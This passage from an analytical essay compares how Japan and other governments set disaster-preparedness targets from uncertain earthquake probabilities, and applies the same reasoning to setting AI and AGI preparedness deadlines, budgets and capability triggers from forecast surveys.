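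The models had already disagreed in 2013. According to the secretariat, that year's report included the 10% to 30% from the second kind of model in its explanatory text, but gave only the higher figure in its main text. As with Parkfield, people who read only the summary missed the lower probability.

Some local officials disliked seeing both ranges. Tokyo Weekender quotes the mayor of Shizuoka calling the gap between them "extremely confusing" and reports that the mayor of Tokoname also objected. The secretariat strongly recommends that officials tell residents the earthquake is in the highest of three danger ranks. That rank starts at 26%, but the secretariat places both ranges in it, although the lower one begins at 20%. Jiji Press' *東海から四国沿岸、高確率 3メートル以上の津波、今後30年* (2020) describes a 26% chance in 30 years as about once in 100 years.

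If officials need a number, the secretariat prefers the higher range, on the principle "act when in doubt". That is a sensible rule for making decisions, because failing to prepare could do far more harm than preparing too early, but it is not evidence that the higher range is more accurate. This distinction is easily lost when the number is reported to the public. The South China Morning Post's *Tsunami from Japan megaquake could destroy 2 million cars* (July 2026) gave "60 to 90 per cent or higher" as the government's probability in its subheading and did not mention the lower range there.

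### Whether the target moved

The government kept the same national target when the probability changed. In 2014 it set out to reduce the expected deaths by about 80% within ten years, from a worst case of 323,000. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, reports that the worst case was still 298,000 by 2025, only 8% lower. Better maps had enlarged the area expected to flood by 30%, which hid some of the progress. But the measures alone would still have cut deaths by only about 20%, according to APP's *Japan updates plan to cut estimated Nankai quake deaths by 80%*.

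In July 2025 the government again set a target of cutting deaths by 80% within ten years, this time from 298,000 to about 60,000. The committee revised the probability less than three months later. The Cabinet Office's *南海トラフ地震防災対策推進基本計画について* (2026) still presented the same target in June 2026. The plan came up again in November, after Japan had created a disaster management agency, but 日本時事新聞's *防災基本計画に初の「国家戦略」* (2026) mentions changes only to the names of the agency and its minister.

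The secretariat argues that plans based on the old 80% remain valid because the higher range includes it. A better reason is that the target doesn't depend on the probability. It concerns how many people would die if the earthquake happened. The estimate of 298,000 deaths assumes a magnitude 9 earthquake late on a windy winter night, and it would be the same if the probability were 40% instead of 80%.

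Japan's targets for other earthquakes don't follow their probabilities either. The next table shows the official probabilities alongside the targets. The probabilities come mostly from the committee's *長期評価による地震発生確率値の更新について* (2026). The targets come from *人的被害に関する減災目標* (2025), a summary by the office of the politician Nobuaki Sato, and, for Tokyo, from the Central News Agency's *東京若強震估釀1.8萬死 日推新版防災計畫拚10年內災損減半* (2026).

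| Earthquake | Chance within 30 years | Worst-case deaths | Ten-year target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nankai Trough, magnitude 8–9 | 60–90% or more, or 20–50% | 298,000 | About 80% fewer |
| Chishima Trench, off Hokkaido, magnitude 8.8 or more | 7–40% | 100,000 | About 80% fewer |
| Tokyo area, about magnitude 7 | About 70% | 18,000 | At least 50% fewer |

Tokyo has a high probability but the least ambitious target, probably because tsunamis would cause most deaths in the other two scenarios, and people can escape a tsunami if they leave quickly. Most deaths in Tokyo would come from fires, which are harder to prevent across a whole city.

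The probability can still matter in deciding which measures are worth their cost. Suppose a seawall would prevent damage worth ten times its price, so that it is worth building if the probability of the disaster is above 10%. Both official ranges for the next 30 years justify building it. The ranges for the ten years of the plan might not, since the two models give almost 0% to 40% and 0.2% to 10%. The 30-year probability is the right one to use here because a seawall lasts for decades. Emergency supplies that expire in five years should be judged by the probability over those five years.

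Probabilities also matter when a government divides money between regions. An earthquake of about magnitude 8 off Nemuro, in Hokkaido, has about a 90% probability of occurring within 30 years. The Nankai Trough looks almost as urgent under the model that uses the harbour data, but much less urgent under the other model. JST's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025) reports that people had asked whether using a special model for the Nankai earthquake alone was inflating its probability.

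### Steps that someone can check

Nobody can observe a fall in expected deaths, so the government has also set targets for particular measures, which it can check without an earthquake. In 2025 it raised the number of these targets from 48 to 205. One is for 60% of households to secure their furniture by the 2035 fiscal year, up from 36% in 2022.

Kochi, a prefecture on the coast facing the trough, has gone further and linked its measures to an estimate of deaths. Its *第６期行動計画(R7~9年度)のバージョンアップの方向性について* gives these figures, which predate a new damage estimate for the prefecture:

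| | May 2013 | March 2025 | Target for March 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 42,000 | 7,800 | 3,500 |
| Earthquake-resistant homes | 74% | 91% | 94% |
| Residents aware of the need to evacuate early | 20% | 70% | 100% |
| Evacuation sites and routes completed | 26% | 100% | 100% |

On these figures, Kochi had already cut expected deaths by 81%. But part of the improvement depends on people leaving as quickly as the calculation assumes. Officials can count evacuation towers before an earthquake, but they can only judge how quickly people would leave by asking them. Nationally, the worst case of 215,000 tsunami deaths assumes that only 20% of people evacuate immediately, and the toll falls to 94,000 if 70% do.

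### L'Aquila: a low probability and a false reassurance

In August 2024 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck at the western end of the Nankai Trough. The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first megaquake advisory, asking people to recheck their preparations and stay alert for a week. No larger earthquake followed. Worldwide, an earthquake of this size is followed by a much larger one within a week only about once in several hundred times, so most advisories will be false alarms. But checking a water supply takes so little effort that it can still be worth doing.

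Italian officials handled a similar problem much worse in 2009. Small earthquakes had shaken L'Aquila for months, and a local technician had alarmed residents with predictions based on radon gas. On 31 March, the day after a shock of about magnitude 4, the national commission on major risks met in the city. Shortly before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection department, told a television reporter that scientists saw no danger because the small shocks were releasing energy. He agreed that people should relax with a glass of wine. Six days later, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people.

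The explanation was wrong. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases about 2,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4.1, so small shocks can't use up the energy of a large one. They make a large earthquake somewhat more likely for a while. Even so, later estimates put the probability well below 1% on any one day.

A rough calculation shows why the right advice was not obvious. Suppose the chance of a large earthquake that week was 0.5%. The one that came killed about 0.4% of the city's roughly 70,000 people. Before it happened, an average resident's chance of dying in such an earthquake that week was therefore

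$$0.005\times0.0044\approx0.00002$$

or about 1 in 45,000. That would hardly justify evacuating a city. For someone in a fragile old house, however, the risk was much higher, and spending a night outdoors after a strong shock was cheap. Some families had a custom of doing so. Relatives of the victims testified that the reassurance had persuaded people to stay inside.

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The case was about a careless assessment of the risk and misleading reassurance, though many news reports said the court had punished the defendants for failing to predict an earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the six experts in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld that decision in 2015.

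After the L'Aquila earthquake, the Italian government asked an international commission how to use short-term forecasts. In *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011), the commission recommended regularly informing the public about short-term probabilities and separating the scientists' work of estimating risk from the officials' work of deciding what to do. Before the earthquake, an official who wanted to prevent panic had described a low probability as "no danger". If he had said that a large earthquake was unlikely but more likely than usual, people in weak buildings could have applied their own thresholds for taking precautions.

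### National risk registers

The UK government uses its National Risk Register to compare risks as different as floods and terrorist attacks. In the 2023 edition, officials put most risks into one of five likelihood bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. The percentages apply to the next five years, or two years for deliberate attacks.

Each boundary is about five times the one below it, so many errors don't change a risk's band. If officials estimate 20% when the right figure is 6%, the risk stays in the same band. But a trivial correction can move an estimate close to a boundary into a different band, which matters if funding depends on the band.

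The likelihood refers to a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of the event, so a milder version may be much more likely than the band suggests. Officials use these scenarios to decide what capacity emergency services need, such as how many casualties they must be able to treat. As in Japan, the probability mainly helps officials set priorities, and the scenario determines how much they prepare.

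The choice of scenario is therefore very important. Before COVID-19, British planners had prepared mainly for an influenza pandemic. In 2024 the official inquiry criticised this reliance on one scenario, which had left the country poorly prepared for a different kind of virus. A more accurate probability of an influenza pandemic would not have solved this problem.

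## Setting AI preparedness targets from survey probabilities

Setting a preparedness target for AI means deciding whether to prepare, by when to be ready, and how much to spend. These decisions need different amounts of precision from a survey. A planner who does not know whether the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2039 is 6%, 20% or 33% can still confidently decide that preparing is worthwhile, but choosing a deadline or a budget is much harder.

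### Whether to prepare

Suppose preparing for AGI would cost a country \$10 billion, and AGI arriving before it was ready would cost it \$500 billion. Under the cost-loss rule, preparing is worthwhile if the chance of AGI is above \$10 billion divided by \$500 billion, or 2%. LEAP's figure of about 20% by 2039 is well above that, and it remains so when corrected for underconfidence (6%) or overconfidence (33%), so the country can decide to prepare without knowing which of the three figures is right.

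But the example assumes that AGI would certainly cause the loss and that preparation would certainly prevent it. Let $h$ be the chance that AGI causes the loss if the country is unready, and $s$ the share of the loss that preparation prevents. With cost $C$ and loss $L$, preparing is worthwhile if

$$p>\frac{C}{h\,s\,L}$$

If $h$ is 10% and preparation prevents the whole loss, the threshold rises from 2% to 20%, which equals the panel's figure. Preparation is then justified at 33% but not at 6%. If preparation prevents only half the loss, the threshold is 40%, and preparation is not justified at any of the three figures.

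A survey about timelines provides neither $h$ nor $s$. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, makes the related point that officials can learn little from a 20% chance of an event about whether a particular policy would change that chance. It recommends asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how their timelines would differ under different policies.

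### By when to be ready

To set a deadline for starting preparations, a planner can choose the highest acceptable probability that AGI arrives before the country is ready. She then finds the date when the survey's cumulative probability of AGI reaches that level and subtracts the time needed to prepare.

If she accepts a 20% chance, she has until 2039 by LEAP's approximate overall figures. If preparation takes eight years, she has to start by 2031. If she accepts a 40% chance, she has until 2050 and can start as late as 2042.

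A stricter planner might accept only a 10% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't report a LEAP date for a probability that low, so she has to guess the shape of the curve before 2039. A straight line from zero in 2026 reaches 10% in about 2032, while a lognormal curve, which rises more slowly at first, reaches it in about 2034. For a 5% chance, the dates are about 2029 and 2032. The strictest targets therefore depend on the part of the curve where the survey provides the least information.

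The next table shows what happens if the panel is too cautious and the probability of AGI reaches each level in half the forecast time. Halving the times, unlike subtracting a fixed number of years from every date, keeps the whole curve in the future. The dates use linear interpolation between LEAP's figures and an assumed preparation time of eight years.

| Accepted chance of being unready | Ready by | Start by | Ready by, if AGI takes half as long | Start by, if AGI takes half as long |
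|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2024 | 2029 | 2021 |
| 20% | 2039 | 2031 | 2032 | 2024 |
| 40% | 2050 | 2042 | 2038 | 2030 |

For a planner who accepts a 20% chance, the deadline moves about six and a half years earlier, so she needed to start in 2024 instead of waiting until 2031. The AI Futures Project expects major milestones as early as 2027, and even an eight-year programme started in 2024 would not be ready by then.

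A planner who has missed the starting date can still calculate the risk of not being ready in time. If she starts at the end of 2026, she will be ready at the end of 2034. The chance that AGI arrives before then is about 12% on LEAP's curve and 25% on the faster curve.

She can also shorten the programme. Cutting it from eight years to three would have her ready five years sooner whichever curve is right, and she has more control over the programme's length than over the forecast's accuracy. A shorter programme also makes small differences between forecasts matter more. If it started at the end of 2026, a three-year programme would be ready for AGI in 2030 but not in 2027, while an eight-year programme would miss both dates. The RAND review calls the difference between those dates "a distinction of limited operational consequence", which is true only of the longer programme.

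### How much to spend

Miscalibration is most harmful when spending is proportional to the probability. Suppose the country spends a tenth of the expected loss, which is the probability times \$500 billion. A 20% chance gives a budget of \$10 billion, and each percentage point of error changes the budget by \$500 million, even if the error crosses no threshold.

The next table applies the earlier corrections to all three decisions. It uses the 2% threshold and an accepted 20% chance of being unready.

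| Correction to LEAP's figures | Chance of AGI by 2039 | Prepare? | Ready by | Proportional budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfidence corrected ($a=2$) | 6% | Yes | 2046 | \$3 billion |
| Probabilities lowered ($b=-1$) | 8% | Yes | 2050 | \$4 billion |
| None | 20% | Yes | 2039 | \$10 billion |
| Overconfidence corrected ($a=0.5$) | 33% | Yes | 2030 | \$17 billion |
| Probabilities raised ($b=1$) | 40% | Yes | 2031 | \$20 billion |

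The answer to "Prepare?" is yes in every case, but the deadline varies by 20 years and the budget by a factor of almost seven. Correcting for overconfidence gives the earliest deadline, though not the highest chance by 2039, because it widens the curve and so adds most to the very early dates.

Proportional spending is simple but rarely the best rule, because the first few billions usually buy the most useful measures. The planner could instead list the available measures and calculate a threshold probability for each. Suppose there are five, costing \$4 billion each, with thresholds of 1%, 4%, 10%, 25% and 50%. At a probability of 6% or 8% she should buy two of them, at 20% three, and at 33% or 40% four. Her budget then varies only between \$8 billion and \$16 billion. The argument about calibration affects only the measures with thresholds of 10% and 25%, so she can concentrate on those.

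### Planning for an early arrival

Many people who work on AI policy think governments should plan for the early part of the distribution. The RAND review recommends this for security and safety. It argues that being unprepared for a dangerous ability would be much worse than building testing facilities too soon. Even if transformative AI didn't arrive until 2050, the facilities and trained staff would be useful in the meantime. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider which problems people could leave for superintelligent AI to help solve later. They separately discuss challenges that arise early and opportunities that disappear early, which people can't postpone.

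*AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), describes a future in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The plan is presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. It gains time by delaying superintelligence instead of speeding up preparation. An eight-year programme started at the end of 2026 would finish four years late for a 2030 deadline, but more than five years before the end of 2040.

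In July 2026, 1,171 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories, who include Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, say that these tools do not yet exist. The statement does not specify a date or level of AI ability at which anyone should use them.

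Preparing too early has costs of its own. Some are easy to calculate. If other investments return 3% a year, spending \$10 billion in 2031 instead of 2042 gives up about \$3.8 billion. The RAND review is more concerned about costs that are hard to measure:

- Rules may be affordable for large AI companies but not for startups.
- Barriers to openly released models may concentrate power in a few laboratories.
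- Restrictions may hold back AI tools that people could use for defence.
- Researchers may abandon promising work, and nobody can count the inventions that result from projects that never started.

Such costs are easy to overlook because they are spread out and appear slowly, while a disaster is obvious. The review also warns that planners can use the heavy losses from being unprepared to justify almost any amount of spending.

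Starting early also risks preparing for the wrong thing, as British planners did when they concentrated on influenza, and an early plan relies on a less accurate picture of the technology. The case for starting early is therefore strongest for measures that take years to put in place and do little harm if nobody needs them, such as training people to test AI systems. It is much weaker for restrictions on what companies and researchers may do.

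### Whether the probabilities are too unreliable to use

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to basing policy on probabilities of this kind at all. They criticize estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, not estimates of when AI will arrive.

In "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters can justify a probability with past cases or with a reliable theory. For example, car insurers have records of many accidents, and astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact from thousands of small impacts and the physics of large ones. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no comparable theory, so forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the 2022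 tournament on existential risks, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against trusting forecasters' estimates of very small risks on the basis of their track records, because a record can't show whether someone exaggerates such risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never states a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably, using the Brier score, that the other forecaster is better.

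That figure is misleadingly large, because in their example the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, roughly 80,000 questions would be enough, and only about 800 of them would concern events with a true probability below 1%. Checking only the 1% forecasts would be even quicker. If someone gives 300 independent events a 1% chance and none of them happens, the forecasts are probably too high, since a calibrated forecaster would see this only 5% of the time. But nobody has a record of 300 forecasts about comparable catastrophes, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right in practice.

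The larger the possible loss, the smaller the probability that justifies acting to prevent it. If extinction is a million times worse than the cost of preventing it, a one-in-a-million chance is enough. A planner would then need to know whether the risk was one in a million or one in a hundred million, and no survey can measure risk that precisely. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

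They also argue, on grounds of political legitimacy, that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that an expert's unexplained guess is not enough. They oppose restrictions on AI development and want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

A commenter on the essay objected that the uncertainty applies in both directions. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or, as they also claim, that restrictions would probably increase the risk. The commenter suggested policies that would help whether the risk is high or negligible. Calling a risk negligible is also an estimate of its probability, and a less precise one than a number. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. That is reasonable for laws that limit what people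 may do, but it gives much less reason to object when a government trains its own staff.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies only partly to AI timelines. A 20% chance of AGI is not a tiny probability, and they accept that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful and that a good record on some milestones is evidence about others. They object that the milestones are badly defined. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96%, but only because the question depends on exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they think are weak evidence of whether AI can replace workers. LEAP's definition of AGI is much closer to real work.

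They also think policymakers should ignore surveys that give only the combined answers of many researchers. This criticism only partly applies to LEAP, because the Forecasting Research Institute also publishes an analysis of the panellists' reasons.

The objection is strongest against $h$, the chance that AGI causes a great loss if it arrives before a country is ready. A planner can accept LEAP's dates and still have only guesses for $h$. Raising the guess from 1% to 100% would lower the threshold in the \$10 billion example from 200%, which no probability can reach, to 2%.

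### Measures that suit many scenarios

One response is to start with measures that would be worthwhile whenever AGI arrives. The RAND review takes this approach and treats forecasts as a way to choose scenarios to prepare for, as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.

The review assesses several signals about AI timelines by how consistent and independent the evidence for them is. It gives a low rating to predictions of specific years and a high one to the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates. The high rating doesn't show that the new dates are accurate, because forecasters who follow the same news can all move too far together. The review also repeats Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken comparison of experts with non-experts. (Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and its human researchers checked and revised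 it.)

For any timeline, it recommends hiring technical experts, learning to evaluate AI systems, tracking trends in their abilities, and holding international talks. It contrasts these measures with policies that make sense only for certain dates, such as imposing strict safety requirements in the near future if AGI will come soon, or waiting to see what happens to jobs if it won't. Officials who adopt such a policy should say which dates they are assuming and when they will reconsider.

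AI companies have supported similar measures. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that his company and many other AI safety advocates had so far focused on preserving options, preparing to react quickly, and helping the world see what was coming. His examples are transparency laws, export controls on chips, and data on how AI affects jobs. He considers these measures insufficient, but says they had seemed to be all that was possible.

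This approach reduces the need for good forecasts but doesn't remove it. A government still has to decide how many evaluators to hire and how quickly, and knowing that evaluators would be useful in any scenario doesn't determine the number. Useful measures can also take too long to put in place. The RAND review says many of its proposals would not be ready in time if AGI arrived within the next few years, and recommends starting immediately with whatever officials can do fastest.

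Governments can at least turn these measures into targets that someone can check, as Kochi did with its evacuation towers. For example, a government might aim to have 200 trained evaluators who can test a new model within a month by the end of 2028. An auditor could check this without knowing when AGI will arrive.

### Triggers instead of dates

Governments can also tie a measure to AI capabilities instead of a date. The RAND review gives two examples of triggers that should make planners reconsider any assumption that AGI is far away: AI that can complete multi-week software projects without help, and AI that substantially automates more than 50% of AI research.

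The review matches triggers to the type of policy. Security measures should respond to what a model can do in tests, since an AI system that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it. Help for workers can respond to actual job losses and changes in wages, though governments need to set up the delivery system years in advance. Support for research and infrastructure needs no trigger, because stopping and starting it is wasteful.

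A planner who uses triggers doesn't have to trust a forecast for 2039, but she does need to know how much warning the trigger will give. Imagine that she wants to be ready when AI can do software tasks that take an expert a month, or about 167 hours, and that preparation takes three years. The review reports that the length of task AI can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Three years is 36 months, so the trigger has to be

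$$\frac{167}{2^{36/7}}\approx 4.7\text{ hours}$$

A trigger of one week, or 40 hours, would give her only about 14 months. If the doubling time fell to three and a half months, the trigger of 4.7 hours would give her 18 months instead of 36. Her new forecast covers a few years instead of several decades. This is an improvement because she can check it sooner, but it can still be wrong.

She may also have missed the trigger already. In May 2026 METR reported an 80% time horizon of just over three hours. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would have passed 4.7 hours by about September.

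Triggers can also be hard to define. Amodei says AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies, but writing code is only part of research, so people could disagree about whether AI has automated more than half of the research. A planner can reduce such disputes by deciding beforehand who will measure the automation and how.

Even a clear trigger has no effect unless someone acts on it. The RAND review notes that AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, and that none of these milestones changed policy dramatically. It therefore advises against automatic responses and recommends using the indicators to guide regular reassessment. This avoids committing officials to a response that no longer fits, but it also makes it easier for them to do nothing. A compromise would be an automatic review that lets officials choose the response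 but gives them a fixed number of days to publish their decision and reasons.

### What governments and companies had adopted by late 2026

The US government had set dates for studying advanced AI, but not for being ready for it. The defence act for the 2026 fiscal year required the Pentagon to establish an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026 and to report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to a legal database entry, AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the committee would study, among other things, whether adversaries were pursuing AGI, and that the report would have to assess what resources the department needed for AI. That assessment could help set a target for readiness.

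In October 2026 President Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The week before, he had announced that the heads of AI companies had signed a voluntary accord. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes the accord as a form of self-policing. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards.

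The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks and planned a system for AI companies to give early warning of hacks and other problems. It did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that officials needed to understand the benefits and dangers before deciding on the role of regulation, according to IANS's *US forms high-level task force to regulate AI superintelligence* (2026).

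The 120 days are a deadline for a decision. Unlike Japan's earthquake targets, none of these American measures sets both a level of readiness and a date for reaching it.

Foreign policy experts expect governments to react late to AI. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) published a survey of 350 experts about the world in 2035. Only 5% expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI, and more than 70% said a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. An accident is easy to recognise but a poor trigger, because it leaves no time to prepare for the harm it causes.

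AI companies have mostly adopted thresholds. The RAND review describes safety frameworks that require stronger protections once a model has a particular dangerous ability. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, the most dangerous rating is "critical". *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, describes OpenAI's announcement in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in one of its models. The article also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether a model had reached a threshold.

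OpenAI's announcement shows that tests may fail to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a company has to decide in advance what to do when the result is unclear. The most cautious rule is to apply the stronger protections as soon as the company can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. A company that waits for proof may leave a dangerous model with weaker protections.

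Companies could also combine thresholds with dates. A sample safety framework by METR (2025), based mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, has a section for a company's estimates of when its models will reach higher risk tiers. The template doesn't bind any company, but a company that made such estimates could subtract the time it needs to build the next tier's protections, as a planner does with a survey curve. If the next tier were only months away, the company would soon learn whether its estimate was right, and after several models it could check its own record for calibration.
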